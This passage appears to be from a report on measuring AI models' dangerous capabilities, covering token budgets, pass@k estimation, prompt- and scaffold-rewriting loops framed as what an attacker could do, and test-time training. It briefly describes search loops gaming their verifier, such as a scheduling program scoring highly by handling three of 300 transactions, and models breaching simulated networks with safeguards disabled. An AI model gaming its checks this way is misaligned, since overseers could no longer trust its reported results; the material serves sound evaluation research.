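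Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates what this could mean for a safety decision with a hypothetical model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the safety threshold were between those scores, the model would be below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

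AISI's individual runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. If the most expensive run used its whole token budget, it cost no more than $1.20 per million tokens, while Anthropic's list price for Fable 5.2 is $8 per million input tokens. Caching probably explains much of the gap, though the models differ too. Multiplying a token budget by the list price can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker would pay.

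Irregular suggests choosing budgets by *cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 runs at each of three budgets. At $2 per run, one run succeeds, for a cost per success of $40. At $10 per run, ten succeed, for $20 per success. At $40 per run, twelve succeed, for about $67 per success. The middle budget has the lowest cost per success, and AISI recommends looking for this minimum to avoid overspending. The middle budget makes sense for estimating what an attack would typically cost. It seems too low as a cap for a safety test, because the two extra successes at $40 per run may be on the hardest tasks, and an attacker with one valuable target would pay for them.

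In July, AISI expressed the same effect as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. At 80% reliability, the best models' horizon on narrow cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. A fixed budget cuts off long tasks first because they tend to need the most tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

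The 14-hour figure deserves some caution. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite and is extrapolated from the fitted curve. It seems safe to conclude that the larger budget raised the horizon several times over, but not that the increase was exactly sevenfold.

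AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its trend estimates even though it knew the cap understated what models could do. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon, and a constant cap allows comparisons over time. But the cap also affects the trend, which was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens for models released over the previous year. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

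The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens in this domain. McFadyen and colleagues found that on the capture-the-flag exercises, newer models solved more tasks, solved the same tasks more reliably, and solved them with fewer tokens. Across the benchmarks, the first two improvements were more consistent than the savings in tokens. A small token cap therefore tends to understate performance most for the newest model, which is usually the one under evaluation.

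Larger inference budgets don't explain every improvement in performance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. When a model succeeds every time, testing it at different budgets can still show how little compute it needs, but evaluators need harder tasks to find the model's limits.

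### One long run or many short ones

An evaluator can use a given number of tokens serially, in one long run, or in parallel, across several independent runs. The standard measure for parallel runs is pass@*k*, but its formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, requires the true success rate *p* of a single attempt. The evaluator has only *n* runs with *c* successes and must estimate pass@*k* from them.

Putting the observed rate *c*/*n* into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The reason is that (1 − *p*)^*k* curves upward as *p* changes, so random errors in the observed rate raise the estimated chance of total failure more than they lower it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased alternative, which asks how often a random choice of *k* runs from the *n* would contain only failures:

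pass@*k* = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*).

If 2 of 12 runs succeed, there are 792 ways to choose 5 runs, and 252 of them include only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 252/792, or 0.68, compared with 0.17 for a single attempt. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 2/12)^5, gives 0.60.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Two successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 48% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts pass@5 between roughly 10% and 96%. The evaluator also has to calculate pass@*k* separately for each task before averaging. If a model always solves two tasks out of twelve and never solves the other ten, its average success rate is again 0.17, but it solves no more tasks with five attempts at each than with one.

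McFadyen and colleagues compared the two uses of compute by either giving one run the full cap for each benchmark or dividing that cap among ten runs. Success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% with one run to 61% with ten shorter ones. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

Dividing the token budget among several runs helps only if each run gets enough to finish the task. Ten runs overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The gain was also smaller for newer models, which make better use of a long run. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who tests only one long run, or only many short ones, may therefore underestimate capability.

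On HealthBench, unusually, more tokens in a single run added almost nothing, yet ten runs raised success from 50% to 78%, where success means reaching the median score. At face value, we can't infer much about repeated sampling from a flat curve for long runs. But some of the gain from ten runs is probably an artefact of grading errors. Another model grades HealthBench, and it overrated 17% of a checked sample by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. It underrated about as many. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but picking the best of ten runs favours the ones that the grader overrated.

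The same check was more reassuring for Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader accepted one wrong answer out of 2,186. At that rate, the chance of wrongly passing a task would be about 0.5% over ten attempts and 5% over a hundred, far too low to explain a gain of 19 points.

Parallel attempts also make no use of what went wrong in earlier ones. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared independent attempts with an agent that revised its work after feedback, using Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks and the agent solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the agent solved 93% while independent attempts stayed at 78%. The tasks are few and small by the standards of late 2026, but the result suggests that performance in a sweep of only independent attempts can level off well below what the model could reach with feedback. Some loops go further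 and use feedback to rewrite the prompt itself.

### Runs that last for days

MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, shows how large a budget long tasks can require. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its version against some of the tests. A solution counts only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test, and about a third of the tests are hidden so that the model can't just memorise the answers.

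Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* notes that many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of inference per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

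Models produced at least one perfect version of 17 of the 25 programs and came within 1% of perfect on four more, according to figures quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). Gotree was presumably one of those four, because even its best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs. Large budgets thus revealed an ability that a $10 limit would have hidden, but would have revealed much less of it in an older model.

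The original programs are open source, so the models had probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for memorisation and found that models succeeded on some that passed the screen and failed on some that didn't, which suggests that memory was not the main cause of their success. MirrorCode also gives the model an unusually good verifier, since the model can compare its work with the original program any number of times. Few dangerous tasks offer that, so the benchmark is better evidence about how long models can work productively than about any particular threat.

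Even these limits can cut a run short. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The original paper allowed 1 billion tokens on all but the largest programs and set no time limit. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have stopped the 19-day run before it was half finished.

### Where more tokens add little

Performance on some tasks hardly improves with more inference compute. *Beyond Success Rate* compared Cybench, a set of offensive security exercises, with a defensive benchmark in which the agent investigates security incidents. Success on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly. On the defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs often did no better.

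Even on Cybench, a larger token budget doesn't always improve performance much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested agents at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, and one model's Cybench score improved only negligibly with the larger budget. How much performance rises depends as much on the model and the range of budgets as on the subject being tested.

AISI thinks that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Results across the benchmarks broadly support this. The clearest case of flat performance is HealthBench, the medical benchmark, though McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold or the benchmark's grader may be the cause. None of these studies measured biological capabilities, so they don't show whether those capabilities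 respond to larger budgets.

Curves that are still rising will also flatten eventually. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds diminishing returns and a plateau for models from every release period it examines. The largest useful budget has grown over time, so a cap that was high enough for one generation of models may be too low for the next. MIRI finds no consistent change in how much models gain per token, which seems to conflict with AISI's finding that newer models gain more. The June study suggests that each finding can be true of different tasks. After a model's first successes, the curve was clearly steeper for newer models on the capture-the-flag exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly differed on the other three benchmarks compared.

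AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a model keeps solving new tasks as the budget grows. If it does, the evaluator should raise the cap or report the score as a lower bound, along with the slope of the score against budget. Readers can rarely make this check from published results. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, system cards and leaderboards, and 42 did not state a token limit.

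## Testing feedback loops that rewrite prompts and agent workflows

A budget sweep varies how long a model works but leaves its prompt and scaffold unchanged. An attacker who reads the failed runs can also change the prompt and scaffold, or have the model change them. To measure the effect of these changes, an evaluator has to separate it from the gain that extra attempts at the same cost would have produced.

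### How a loop improves a model with fixed weights

The model attempts a task, and a verifier reports whether it succeeded. After a failure, the model reads the record of its attempt, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt, a memory file, or the workflow (the order in which the scaffold plans, calls the model and uses tools). It then tries again, starting from the revised version.

What the loop writes may be useful only for the task at hand. In the library example, a note that card 31 has a smudged year helps only with card 31. Such notes are enough for an attacker who can retry freely, but an attacker who gets only one attempt needs lessons that carry over from practice.

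### The Princeton study

Wei and colleagues tested both situations with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, running in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag exercises. They used InterCode CTF, a set of 100 exercises drawn from a competition for high school students. They dropped 10 that could not be solved, mostly because the required servers had gone offline, and divided the rest into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. The simulated attacker had eight hours on one H100 processor, which cost less than $36, and could change five things.

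| Method | What the attacker changes | When the attacker spends the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing (the agent starts afresh) | During the task |
| Longer runs | The limit on rounds, or steps, per attempt | During the task |
| Prompt refinement | A note added to the task prompt after each failure | During the task |
| Self-training | The model's weights | Before the task |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffold's code | Before the task |

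For prompt refinement, the model read its latest failed run and wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. For workflow refinement, a copy of the same model proposed new scaffold code after seeing how earlier scaffolds scored on the development tasks.

With a limit of 20 rounds, the unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. Within the eight hours, the best method raised that figure by more than 40% in relative terms, to a little over 81%. Wei and colleagues concluded that prompt refinement had the highest risk potential of the five methods.

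### How much of the gain came from retrying

The baseline allows one attempt per task, whereas the best results count a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeded. The success rate would therefore have risen even if the model's notes had been useless. The study's appendix sorts the failed runs by cause, so we can estimate the size of that increase. The table gives the average number of the 36 test tasks that remained unsolved.

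| Attempts | Plain repetition | Prompt refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.08 | 16.20 |
| 2 | 11.51 | 11.20 |
| 5 | 8.86 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 6.99 | 6.70 |

Ten plain attempts solve 80.6% of the tasks, 39% above the baseline, and ten attempts with refinement solve 81.4%, 40% above it. This difference of 0.3 tasks means little, because the two figures in the first row differ by 1.1 tasks even though both measure a single attempt with the original prompt. The notes seem to have helped more after five attempts, when refinement was 0.9 tasks ahead.

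Each refinement also uses more compute than a plain attempt. Wei and colleagues estimate that eight GPU-hours is enough for 33 plain attempts or 15 refinements. If a similar ratio holds for smaller budgets, ten plain attempts use about as much compute as four or five refinements and leave fewer tasks unsolved (7.0, against 8.0 to 8.9). Wei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by plotting gain against compute. However, they ran each task only 12 times by default, which isn't enough to estimate success within 33 attempts, so their comparison may not have given plain retrying its full budget.

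The study is good evidence that a single-attempt test can miss a lot of capability that takes little effort to elicit, but much weaker evidence that rewriting the prompt adds any benefit beyond retrying.

The study is also small, with only 36 test tasks, so each is worth 2.8 percentage points. The published confidence intervals cover variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. With so few tasks, a success rate of 81% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The tasks were also easy. On two harder sets, the same agent failed an average of 193.5 out of 200 tasks and 37.4 out of 40 on a single attempt. Wei and colleagues tried only repeated attempts and longer runs on those sets, so we don't know whether prompt refinement helps with tasks that the model almost never solves. The model also dates from 2024 and is far weaker than those on sale in late 2026.

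### What preparation added

The gains were smaller for stateful targets, where only the first attempt counts. Allowing more than 40 rounds did not help further. Workflow refinement reduced unsolved tasks from 16.2 to 13.2 after two rewrites, which raises single-attempt success from 55% to 63%. The ninth version was no better, with 13.4 tasks unsolved. The new workflows eliminated failures in which the agent's output broke the required format (2.9 tasks on average), but more runs ran out of rounds. Much of the improvement thus came from fixing the connection between the model and its tools. Each rewrite took about two GPU-hours, almost all spent scoring the new version on the development tasks, so the budget allowed only about three rewrites.

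Of the five methods, only self-training changes the model's weights. Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on the development tasks, kept the 33 successful runs, and fine-tuned the model on them for either 5 or 10 epochs (passes through the data). They report that the 5-epoch model beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. The 10-epoch model did better on the first attempt at the development tasks but gave less varied answers, so it gained less from retrying.

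The appendix doesn't support the claimed benefit at 5 epochs. It lists 16.2 unsolved test tasks for the original model, 16.8 after 5 epochs and 16.6 after 10. The paper doesn't explain the conflict, so it seems best to treat the benefit as unproven. The loss of variety has better support, since the number of runs that ended in the agent repeating itself doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 after 10 epochs. Training and its evaluation took 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, leaving little for retries.

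### Evolutionary search at equal cost

Evolutionary search is a more elaborate loop in which a model writes many candidate programs, a verifier scores them, and the model edits the best ones to produce the next generation. The method has produced new mathematical results, but researchers have often compared it with weak alternatives.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared such systems with two simple methods. One draws independent programs and keeps the best. The other also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four, and the method with earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve found a known good solution to a packing problem in all three runs with its usual prompt,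 which contains expert hints, but in only one of three runs without the hints. An evaluator who gives hints only to the loop will therefore credit the loop with the expert's knowledge.

Their experiment on agent workflows is closer to what an attacker would do. They let several methods search for a workflow that answers competition mathematics questions, using one year's questions for the search and the next year's as the test. Every workflow found by search scored more than 10 points lower on the test questions than on the search questions. Asking the model each question five or ten times and taking the most common answer led to a drop of about 5 points, and a higher test score than any of the searched workflows.

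The drop is largely a selection effect. Suppose 20 workflows all have a true success rate of 60%, and an evaluator scores each on 50 tasks. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 73% on average. This would look like a 13-point improvement, even though all the workflows are equally good. Gideoni and colleagues re-ran the winning workflows and got lower scores than in the search.

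Comparing search methods by the number of programs they generate can also mislead. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that a fresh attempt used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, while one step of evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 because its prompt includes earlier programs. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolutionary search about six times the compute. At equal tokens, its advantage was 5% or less for 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It was 23% to 28% for the other three, which all involved a geometry problem that rewards gradual improvement.

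These results don't justify leaving evolutionary search out of an evaluation. When the comparison ended, evolutionary search was still improving, while independent sampling had nearly stopped. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolutionary search had an average advantage of 30% on three of the tasks. In an earlier study, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), one search strategy looked worst when run once and best when run forty times. A short trial of one method is therefore a poor basis for deciding that search doesn't help.

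### Learned prompts and memory

*GEPA* (2025), widely cited in support of learned prompts, describes a system that reviews a sample of attempts, proposes changes to the prompt, and combines the changes that work. The system beat a reinforcement learning method that used 24,000 attempts, and improved on the leading prompt optimiser by more than 10%. This suggests that someone without access to the weights can get some of the benefits of training. But an evaluator needs to compare the system with plain retries at the same cost to find out how much more an attacker gains from it.

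The gains also vary a lot between models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 141 optimisation runs on chess puzzles with eight models. One small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, overtook two that had started ahead of it. In other cases, the optimiser found no better prompt and returned the original.

Memory seems to save effort more reliably than it adds ability. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents verified lessons from earlier work and tested the agents on 111 other tasks. Across five comparisons, success rose by 0 to 4.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero. Token use fell in four of the five, by up to about 20%. This reduction still matters for an attacker with a fixed budget, because it allows more attempts.

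The content of the feedback may matter more than the memory system. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent using Mistral Large solved 13 tasks without memory. It solved 16 at least once when it learned from experience, and 32 when it learned from instruction. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that an attacker with an expert to correct the agent could gain much more than one without. The lessons also helped a different model, so one attacker could build a memory store and share it with others.

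### Whether improvements carry over to new tasks

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested this more thoroughly than the Princeton study. Many researchers call the scaffold a harness. In the study, models wrote complete scaffolds for playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Each model then revised its scaffold twice after seeing the results of five development games. Another 20 games, which the models never saw while revising, served as the test. The study covered 27 independently built scaffolds.

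The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 on the test games, on a scale of 0 to 100. The interval around the test gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so there may have been no real gain. An evaluator who looked only at the development games would have overstated the improvement threefold. The models never kept an old version, even when the new one was worse. Picking the version that scored best on the development games raised the average test gain to 4.53 points, with an interval that excludes zero.

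Adapting a scaffold during the task may work better than evolving it on other tasks beforehand. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another study in which a scaffold that adapted during each ARC-AGI-3 game improved substantially, while scaffolds that evolved on one set of command-line tasks gained little on new ones. If the same holds for dangerous tasks, attackers who can retry have more to gain from these loops than those who get one attempt.

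Human engineers have improved performance far more than the models' own revisions have. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 on the public games with a simple scaffold and 100 with scaffolds developed under human guidance. The engineers could study those games, so the comparison probably overstates what they would achieve on new ones. Even so, an evaluator who tests only automatic improvement may miss most of what a skilled attacker could achieve.

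### Whether stronger models gain more

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, found that mid-range models gained the most from revised scaffolds. On a software engineering benchmark, the revisions added 19.3 points for the mid-range Qwen3-235B, but only 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The weaker model often failed to open the notes written for it or stopped following them partway through, while the stronger model had less room to improve.

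The choice of model to write the notes made surprisingly little difference. Notes from a 9-billion-parameter model helped about as much as notes from Opus 4.6, and scores with notes from the best and worst models differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. An attacker can therefore probably use a cheap model for the reflection step.

Results for newer models conflict. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), ten rounds of search found no improvement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already solved 70.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the same benchmark, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that six frontier models gained between 5.6 and 9.2 points by editing their own scaffolds, including two that started above 83%. The average gain of 7.3 points equals six or seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so some of it could come from fitting the scaffold to those particular tasks. But if the gain is real, it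 eliminates over 40% of the remaining failures for a model that started at 84%.

The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) concludes that frontier models benefit mainly on long, complex tasks. That would explain small gains on benchmarks that these models have nearly solved. It also means evaluators can't use those small gains to rule out larger gains on the hardest dangerous tasks, which usually decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

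### A procedure for evaluators

For a target that allows retries, the evaluator can run the loop separately on each test task, clearing the memory between tasks, and count the tasks solved within the budget. For a target that allows one attempt, the loop should run only on development tasks. The evaluator then freezes the prompt, memory and workflow and gives the agent one attempt at each test task. The development and test sets need a similar mix of difficulty, and closely related tasks should go into the same set, because what the loop learns from a development task could otherwise reveal the solution to a test task.

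Evaluators should compare each loop with independent attempts and with a single longer run, both at the same total cost as the loop, including the tokens it uses for reflection and for scoring rejected versions. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, raising the budget from $5 to $10 per task increased Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 11.0% to 19.2%. An evaluator who compared a $10 loop with a $5 baseline could therefore credit the loop with a gain of about 8 points that came from the larger budget. For memory, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends further comparisons with an agent that has no memory, one that sees its full history, and one that searches a fixed collection of documents.

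The evaluator should choose the best version on the development tasks and then score it again from scratch. Gideoni and colleagues suggest testing every version briefly, then testing the top 20% for longer, which they estimate halves the cost. For the final score, they recommend at least 300 question-runs, such as 30 questions run ten times each.

Evaluators should run the loop until gains stop, and report evidence that they have stopped. Wei and colleagues recommend this for attempts and rounds, though their own curves hadn't flattened after ten attempts. The tenth plain attempt added an average of 0.3 solved tasks, and the tenth refinement added 0.2. If the budget runs out before gains stop, the result is a lower bound, as in a budget sweep.

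### Leakage and looping in the logs

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the loop. In InterCode CTF, each task's description and answer are in the same file, so evaluators should check whether the agent opened it. They should also search saved prompts, memories and workflow code for test answers and details of particular test tasks. A correct answer with no work leading up to it is another warning sign.

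The verifier can also leak information about the test cases. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that improved a model's scaffold and weights for classifying Chinese criminal cases. During the weight updates, the reward came from running the model's programs on the test cases, so the final accuracy of 70.1% is not an independent measure of performance on unseen cases.

A loop may also produce programs that satisfy the verifier without doing the task. In one experiment by Oved and colleagues, the winning program for scheduling 300 transactions scored about five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only three of them. Selection then spread this shortcut to other programs, and in the worst run the 69 top-scoring programs all used it. Once the researchers excluded such programs, the advantage over the baseline fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. If scores jump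 suddenly, or a group of winners all work the same way, the evaluator should re-run the programs with a separate check that they complete the whole task.

Looping is easier to spot. Wei and colleagues flagged any failed run in which the agent issued the same command throughout its last five rounds. In one example, an agent with a limit of 60 rounds began repeating itself at round 5 and continued to the end, so a higher limit would not have helped. Evolutionary search can also repeat itself. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines added during a search were identical to lines the search had already deleted, and that this share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. A score that levels off while the agent repeats itself shows only that this feedback loop is stuck. Before reporting that gains have stopped, the evaluator should try a fresh start or a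 different method.

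## Testing weight updates made during the task

A loop that rewrites prompts can stop improving results because the model has to process what it learned from earlier attempts again each time, and the context window eventually fills up. Test-time training stores this information in the model's weights instead. To measure how much this helps, an evaluator has to compare the updated model with a frozen copy given the same number of attempts.

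### How an update works

Suppose the library from the earlier example lets a model train on its date-conversion problem. The model writes four programs, which convert 170, 150, 180 and 140 of the 200 cards correctly and so earn rewards of 0.85, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.70. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

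The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.079, so the four values are 0.63, −0.63, 1.26 and −1.26. Training then adjusts a small adapter so that the model becomes more likely to write programs like the one that got 180 cards right and less likely to write ones like the one that got 140. The updated model writes four more programs, the script scores them, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the library keeps the best program from all the rounds and can discard the adapter.

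The cycle needs a signal to learn from. Researchers have used worked examples supplied with the task, agreement among the model's own answers, and programs that check each answer. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes that the field mostly lacks a theory of how test-time training works, so evaluators need experiments to judge how much each signal can improve a model.

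### Worked examples in the task

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to statistical methods of the 1970s, which fitted a new model to the data points nearest each query. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models solving ARC puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. Each puzzle has two to seven example pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, which the model must apply to a new grid. The researchers trained a separate adapter on each puzzle's examples and on altered copies of them. Sharing one adapter across all the puzzles made the results worse, although it helped on a different set of reasoning tasks.

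This approach requires solved examples of the problem, which an attacker facing a new problem may not have. An attacker with many solved examples could fine-tune the model on them beforehand.

Also in 2024, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with help from test-time training. For each problem, the system generated a set of easier problems and trained on them with reinforcement learning.

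### Agreement among the model's own answers

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can train on questions without being given the answers. Test-time reinforcement learning samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Niu and colleagues class the method as a hybrid of learning and extra computation, because finding the most common answer requires so many samples.

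On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2%. The updated models also beat a majority vote by the original model, which is a fairer baseline than a single answer because a user can take a vote without training the model. According to *CoRE* (2026), the average gain from this kind of training was 20.4 points across 42 pairings of models and benchmarks.

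GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more relevant to concerns about biology than AIME. The same Qwen model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. Across the six models in the main experiment, the average gain was about 15 points on AIME and 2.4 points on GPQA. Several of these models started close to the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, and a vote among guesses provides little useful training signal.

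*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B gained 21.3 and 28.4 points on two tests but only 0.3 on a third, where it started at 1.5%. Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing on a test where it started at 0.8%. Agreement seems to make existing ability more reliable, but there is little sign that it creates ability where the model had almost none.

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 10 of 64 answers are "12", which is wrong, 6 are "15", which is right, and the other 48 are scattered wrong answers. Training then rewards "12". The 48 scattered answers rightly get no reward, so 75% of the rewards are accurate, yet every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the popular wrong answer then gains votes in each round, and shows that checking answers with tools can reverse this.

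*TRUER* (2026) found that, in one training run on mathematics questions, rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors by the end, and further training didn't consistently make the rewards more accurate. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a warning sign that can be detected without an answer key. Before the model locks onto an answer, its most common answer to the question changes less and less often. A second measure, which also needs no answer key, is meant to distinguish a model that is settling on the right answer from one that is settling on a wrong one. If that measure proves reliable on other tasks, it would give an attacker who can't check answers some idea of which ones to trust.

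### TTT-Discover

In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues published TTT-Discover, which learns from an executable verifier. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a rank-32 adapter. The system keeps a store of earlier solutions. At each step it picks eight starting points from the store, favouring those that have led to high scores but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The model makes 64 attempts from each starting point, 512 in all. The verifier scores the attempts, and the system then updates the adapter once and adds the new solutions to the store. After 50 steps, the system returns the best of the 25,600 attempts.

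The model reads about 3,000 tokens and writes about 16,000 in an average attempt, so a full run uses nearly 490 million tokens. Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the cost at about $500 per problem on the Tinker training service.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, which makes sense for a model that many people will use many times. Someone with a single problem needs only one very good attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

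*J* = log E[*e*^(*βR*)],

where *R* is the reward for an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and *β* controls how much extra weight the best attempts get.

For example, a model that always earns 0.6 has a higher average reward than one that earns 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the tenth time (0.60 against 0.55). With *β* = 10, however, *J* is 6.0 for the steady model and 7.8 for the erratic one, so training moves towards the model that sometimes finds a perfect solution. A large *β* can make early training unstable, and a small one gives too weak a signal later on, so TTT-Discover adjusts *β* for each starting point.

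### Comparison with 25,600 frozen attempts

The researchers gave the frozen model the same number of attempts and kept its best result. In the table below, a GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor.

| Problem | Previous record | Best of 25,600 frozen attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel for protein-structure software, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
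| Erdős minimum overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Kernel for language models, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| Programming contest, geometry (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
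| Programming contest, scheduling (higher is better) | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

If we treat each previous record as a danger threshold, the frozen model passes one of the eight thresholds and TTT-Discover passes six. TTT-Discover set no record on the second autocorrelation bound or the language-model kernel. On two circle-packing problems, which the table leaves out, it only matched the best known solutions.

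The difference varies widely between problems. On the Erdős problem, the frozen model beat the previous record and made 38% of TTT-Discover's improvement. On the protein-structure kernel, it fell far short of TTT-Discover's result.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search system that uses the same frozen model, on some of the problems. OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many responses hit the model's 32,768-token limit before finishing, so the comparison understates what evolutionary search can do. Even so, OpenEvolve scored 0.70 on the gene data, close to TTT-Discover's 0.71 and above the previous record.

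### How much of the gain came from the weights

Unlike repeated sampling, TTT-Discover updates the weights and starts new attempts from earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences on the protein-structure kernel. The table gives the runtime of the fastest kernel from each run, in microseconds. The researchers timed these kernels themselves, so the full system's result differs slightly from the one above.

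| Weight updates | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Rewarding the average attempt | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Rewarding the best attempts | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions made the kernel 2.6 times as fast without any training. Weight updates then sped it up by a further factor of 1.7, but only with the objective that favours the best attempts. When every attempt started from scratch, updates made almost no difference. The gap between 1,161 and 5,390 microseconds therefore greatly overstates what the weight updates contributed.

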